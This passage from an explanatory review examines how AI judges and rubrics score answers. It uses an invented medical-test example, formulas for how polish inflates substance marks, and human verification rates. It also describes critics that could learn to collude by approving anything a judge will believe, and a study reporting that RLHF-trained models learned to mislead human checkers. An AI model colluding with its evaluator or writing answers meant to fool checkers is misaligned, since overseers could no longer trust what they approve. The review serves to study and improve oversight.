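Sensible instructions had made the first judge worse in consultancy, and this accounted for about half of debate's apparent advantage for that judge. The instruction to verify claims independently may be one reason. In one debate, both sides correctly said that a program worked, but the judge described a bug that the line of code above made impossible. The second judge did better with the instructions, partly because they helped it write its verdicts in a form the software could read. Developers can't assume that instructions tested on one AI judge will work for another.

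The rule that both debaters may be right was always in place, so its effect is unknown. These critics rarely objected to correct answers, doing so in at most 1.7% of the logic debates and between 3.0% and 10.7% of the programming debates. They more often approved wrong answers, in 7% to 20% of debates.

That tendency could get worse in training. If both models earn a reward whenever the judge accepts both the answer and the critic's approval, the critic gains by approving anything the judge is likely to believe. This resembles the collusion that Irving and colleagues feared would occur if both debaters earned rewards for honesty. Elasky and colleagues tested only how accurately judges label finished answers, so nobody has yet seen how critics behave after training under this rule.

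## One pair of answers scored under six rubrics

The studies in earlier sections used different texts and judges, so their results don't show how one rubric compares with another. This section applies six rubrics to the same two answers, new versions of the earlier pair about the medical test. The answers and all their marks are invented for illustration.

The polished answer still puts the probability at 99%. It is confidently written and well organised, recommends a referral, and has six citations. Four support true but minor points, such as how a laboratory runs the test. The other two are irrelevant to the sentences they follow, and none supports the 99%. The plain answer begins "I think it's about 9%", gives the calculation in one dense paragraph, and cites a textbook chapter on testing for rare diseases.

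Two judges mark the answers out of 10. The careful judge works out the probability, opens every link and marks style and substance separately. The hurried judge does none of this. The polished answer leads by 5 points on style, and the hurried judge adds 70% of that lead, or 3.5 points, to its mark for substance.

| | Polished, wrong | Plain, right |
|---|---|---|
| Style, both judges | 9 | 4 |
| Substance, careful judge | 5 | 8 |
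| Substance, hurried judge | 8.5 | 8 |

The careful judge gives the polished answer 5 for substance because most of its background information is accurate.

### The six scores

1. **Overall mark.** The judge's overall impression is the average of the style and substance marks.
2. **40/40/20 sheet.** On WSDC's scale for debates, style and content each get 24 to 32, so a mark of 0 becomes 24 and a 10 becomes 32. Both answers get 14 for strategy.
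3. **Essay rubric.** This is the one Rezaei and Lovorn tested. The style mark determines the 25 marks for organisation, and the substance mark determines the 50 for argument. Sources earn 15 marks times the share of citations that support their sentences, and the hurried judge assumes they all do. Neither answer has spelling mistakes, so both get 10 for mechanics.
4. **Itemised rubric.** An answer earns 8 points for giving about 9%, 4 for explaining why the disease's rarity matters and 3 for recommending a follow-up. It loses 5 for calling the result conclusive and 2 for irrelevant citations.
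5. **Gate.** *KWBench* (2026), a test of AI models on professional work, gives zero if any mandatory criterion fails. Otherwise the score is 0.40 + 0.35*g* + 0.25*i*, where *g* and *i* are the shares of "good-to-have" and "ideal" criteria met. Here the mandatory criterion is a correct probability. The good-to-have criteria are explaining rarity and recommending a follow-up, and the ideal ones are sound citations and easy reading.
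6. **Style-adjusted vote.** Each point of difference in the overall mark adds 0.3 to the log-odds of a vote. The polished answer is two units longer and one unit ahead on citations. With the length coefficient from LMSYS and the citation coefficient from Miroyan and colleagues, the correction is 2 × 0.249 + 0.209 = 0.707.

| Rubric | Polished, careful judge | Polished, hurried judge | Plain, both judges |
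|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mark | (9 + 5)/2 = 7 | (9 + 8.5)/2 = 8.75 | (4 + 8)/2 = 6 |
| 40/40/20 sheet | 31.2 + 28 + 14 = 73.2 | 31.2 + 30.8 + 14 = 76 | 27.2 + 30.4 + 14 = 71.6 |
| Essay rubric | 22.5 + 25 + 10 + 10 = 67.5 | 22.5 + 42.5 + 15 + 10 = 90 | 10 + 40 + 15 + 10 = 75 |
| Itemised rubric | (3 − 5 − 2)/15 = −27% | (3 − 5)/15 = −13% | (8 + 4)/15 = 80% |
| Gate | 0 | 0.40 + 0.175 + 0.25 = 82.5% | 0.40 + 0.175 + 0.125 = 70% |
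| Style-adjusted vote | 0.3 − 0.707 = −0.407, or 40% | 0.825 − 0.707 = 0.118, or 53% | 60% (careful), 47% (hurried) |

Under the first two rubrics, the polished answer wins even with the careful judge, who knows it is wrong, because it gains more on style than it loses on substance. Under the essay rubric, it no longer wins with the careful judge. The low weight for mechanics doesn't cause this change, because AI models rarely misspell words and both answers get full marks for mechanics. Most of the reward for presentation is in the 25 marks for organisation and clarity.

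With the hurried judge, the polished answer wins under every rubric except the itemised one. It does not win there because the rubric's author wrote "about 9%" into the list. If the item were "gives the correct probability", the hurried judge might award those 8 points too, and the polished answer would rise from −13% to 40%.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) supports this explanation. It describes a system that turns exams into rubrics that AI judges use for marking. Small, cheap judges gave the same scores as expensive ones and did not favour longer answers. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less with each other. The official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect. But these exam questions had official answers, and many requests to a chatbot don't.

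How a rubric handles negative scores also matters. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises any reply's negative score to zero, so the polished answer would score the same as a blank one. *InclusionMed*, which uses a related test called HealthBench Professional, applies the minimum only to the final average, so a harmful reply can lower a model's result more than a blank one would.

### Why a separate column may not help

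The hurried judge's results follow from a short formula. Let *S* be the wrong answer's lead on style, *C* the right answer's lead on substance, and *h* the share of the style lead that leaks into the substance mark. The right answer's visible lead on substance is then only *C* − *hS*. If the rubric gives style a weight of *s* and substance a weight of *c*, the wrong answer wins when

*sS* > *c*(*C* − *hS*).

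Even if a rubric's author sets *s* to zero, the wrong answer still wins whenever *hS* > *C*. In the example, *S* is 5, *C* is 3 and *h* is 0.7, so the leak is worth 3.5 points, more than the right answer's lead of 3.

Rearranging the formula gives the largest leak that a rubric can tolerate, *C*/*S* − *s*/*c*.

| Weight for style | Weight for substance | The wrong answer wins if *h* is above |
|---|---|---|
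| 50% | 50% | It wins without any leak |
| 25% | 75% | 0.27 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.49 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.60 |

Cutting the style weight from 50% to 10% helps a great deal, and removing the last 10% helps much less. No choice of weight helps once *h* exceeds 0.60.

Gunjal and colleagues write that factual correctness must outweigh stylistic clarity and that assigning weights ensures this. By the formula, weights can ensure it only if the leak is small. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* points out that weighted sums also treat the criteria as independent, when in practice they interfere with one another.

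Rezaei and Lovorn's marks give a rough idea of how large the leak can be. The polished essay led by 25% of the available marks on mechanics and by about 9% on the two criteria for argument. If the correct essay deserved at least as many marks for argument as the polished one, *h* was at least 0.09/0.25, or 0.36.

Rating each quality separately may help AI judges more than people. When Wu and Aji replaced a single score with separate ratings, AI judges' evaluations improved significantly, especially of factual accuracy, but crowd workers' evaluations did not change significantly.

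### Lowering the weight and lowering the leak

Reducing *s* and reducing *h* are different tasks, and only two of the six designs do both.

| Design | Effect on the weight of style | Effect on the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mark | Leaves the weight to the judge | None |
| 40/40/20 sheet | Sets it equal to the weight of content | None |
| Essay rubric | Lowers it | None |
| Itemised rubric with the answers written in | Removes it, unless the list has style items | Lowers it |
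| Gate | Removes it for answers that fail | None, so the check itself can be biased |
| Style-adjusted vote | Subtracts it for the features measured | Subtracts it for the features measured |

The style-adjusted vote does both tasks because it works on the final verdict. The wrong answer's overall lead is (*s* + *ch*)*S* − *cC*, and a statistical model of the votes estimates *s* + *ch* as one number. The adjustment therefore works whether voters liked length for its own sake or thought that a longer answer was better reasoned. But in the example it removes the effects of length and citations but not of the confident tone, so the polished answer still gets 53% of the hurried votes.

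Itemised rubrics often contain style items. In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, style items such as "clear, jargon-free language" carried 11.3% of the weight, while items requiring that an answer contain no incorrect statements carried 3.6%.

Another way to reduce the leak between criteria is to have the judge score each one in a separate pass, without seeing the other marks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested this on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which are marked on five official criteria. It measured this leak, or halo, as the correlation between a judge's marks for different criteria after adjusting statistically for the essay's quality and the judge's strictness. Six cheaper AI models first marked all five criteria together, then each one separately. The median correlation fell from .31 to .16, with decreases for five of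 the six models.

That correlation isn't the same as *h*, but if separate passes also halved *h* in the example, from 0.7 to 0.35, the plain answer would regain a lead in the substance scores, of 3 − 1.75 = 1.25 points. It would then win as long as style had less than 20% of the weight. Separate passes can't remove the whole leak, since the judge still reads the same fluent text each time.

### A gate is only as good as its check

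*KWBench* argues for a gate using the example of a financial model with the wrong discount rate. Such a model does harm however well written the report is, so partial credit would reward fluency. But someone still has to decide which answers pass the gate.

If a fraction *q* of answers are right, and the judge passes right answers at a rate *a* and wrong ones at a rate *f*, the share of passed answers that are right is

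*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic rates. In its experiment, 162 people checked AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals, and 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, one had the three most relevant paragraphs and one had an explanation from an AI model. The first two columns of figures below follow from the published averages for accuracy and acceptance.

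| Help for the judge | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Passed answers that are right | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 26% | 9% | 89% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 19% | 16% | 91% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 60% | 2% | 79% | 25.4 |

Overall accuracy hid most of this difference because most of the answers were right. Accuracy was 86% with the full article and 81% with the AI explanation, and it did not differ significantly among the three groups. If only 30% of the answers had been right, then at the same rates, 60% of passed answers would have been right with the full article and 41% with the AI explanation.

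The explanations may have done so badly because Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each answer, though it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. Participants were told that a different AI would check the answer, so they believed they had an independent checker when the model was in effect a consultant.

In the constructed example, the polished answer, which is wrong, scores 82.5% whenever it passes the gate, and the plain one never scores more than 70%. The polished answer therefore wins as often as the judge passes it, which would be 26% of the time at the first group's rate and 60% at the third's. A probability puzzle is probably harder to check than a fact in an article. About 40% of the magistrate judges given the barrel problem chose the right range, and roughly as many made the same mistake as the polished answer. If such judges applied the gate and passed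 only answers that matched their own, the polished answer would average 0.4 × 82.5 = 33% and the plain one 0.4 × 70 = 28%.

Other studies found that people accepted wrong answers at similar rates. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, people who had three minutes to check an answer about a long text accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers, and people who had ten minutes to check a program accepted 30% of the wrong programs. The paper reports that after the models were trained on human approval, these rates rose to 65% to 70% for the texts and 48% for the programs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that increase in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attributing much of it to major bugs in the training code. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. Their criticism concerns the training, so the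 rates from before it are more trustworthy.

AI models are poor at screening out their own wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) examined models answering questions about medical images and found that the odds of a checking error were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong. Newer judges are also not always better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement score with physicians on HealthBench's general criteria was 0.62, compared with 0.71 for the older GPT-4.1 and 0.65 for the average physician.

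Developers can avoid most of these problems where a program can do the checking. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, leaves less than 1% of its total weight to AI judges.

### What the safeguards cost

At the speeds Irons and colleagues measured, checking 1,000 answers would take nearly 13 hours with the full article and about 7 with AI explanations. With an itemised rubric, the expert who writes the list does much of this work in advance. This is worthwhile if many answers to the same question need marking, as in an exam or a training run, but not if someone asks the question only once.

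A stricter gate also rejects more right answers. If two judges with the full article both had to approve an answer and their errors were independent, they would pass 7% of wrong answers instead of 26%, but reject 17% of right ones instead of 9%. A pass mark can be harsher still if the judge is strict. Sunkavalli applied a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 to the ENEM essays, and 56% of them passed on the human marks but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting for the model's strictness with 100 human-marked essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed on the model's marks and failed on the human ones.

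A gate can also discard information that developers need. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, four of the models earned full credit on only 1% to 4% of their attempts. An all-or-nothing score could hardly separate them, while partial credit spread them between 32% and 40%. The benchmark therefore gives zero for some failures and caps the score for others, for example at 60%. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tells its AI judge to give no more than 40 when a core claim is proven false. In the example, a 60% cap would keep the polished answer below the plain one, but the polished answer could still beat a right answer that met none of the optional criteria, which would score only 40%.

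The loss of information is worse in training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Many training methods compare a group of answers to the same question, and the model learns nothing from a group of zeros. If a model gets a hard question right 5% of the time, all the answers in a group of 16 will be wrong 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶).

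Finally, a rubric that ignores style can make answers less clear. It doesn't reward the plain answer for setting out its calculation line by line, although this would help a judge check it. Kirchner and Chen (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that training a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems can make its solutions harder to follow. They then trained it to write correct solutions that a smaller model could verify, and people with limited time became more accurate at checking them. People became less accurate at checking solutions from a version trained to get errors past the smaller model, so writing for a checker helps only when the writer also has to be right.

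Even the hesitant "I think" may be useful. Irons and colleagues cite research in which first-person hedging made people trust an AI system less and judge its answers more accurately. A rubric that rewards a confident tone would discourage such hedging.

Training a model for clarity can make it less accurate, a loss that researchers call the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose to avoid it by using two models. One learns only to solve the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that it is easy to check, while keeping the same answer.

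The same division of work might help with grading. If one model rewrote both answers about the medical test in the same style, *S* would be close to zero, and neither the weight of style nor the leak would matter much. Kim and Lee designed their method to make solutions checkable, so a developer who wanted to use it to compare rival answers would first have to make sure that the rewriting didn't repair or hide the wrong answer's mistake.
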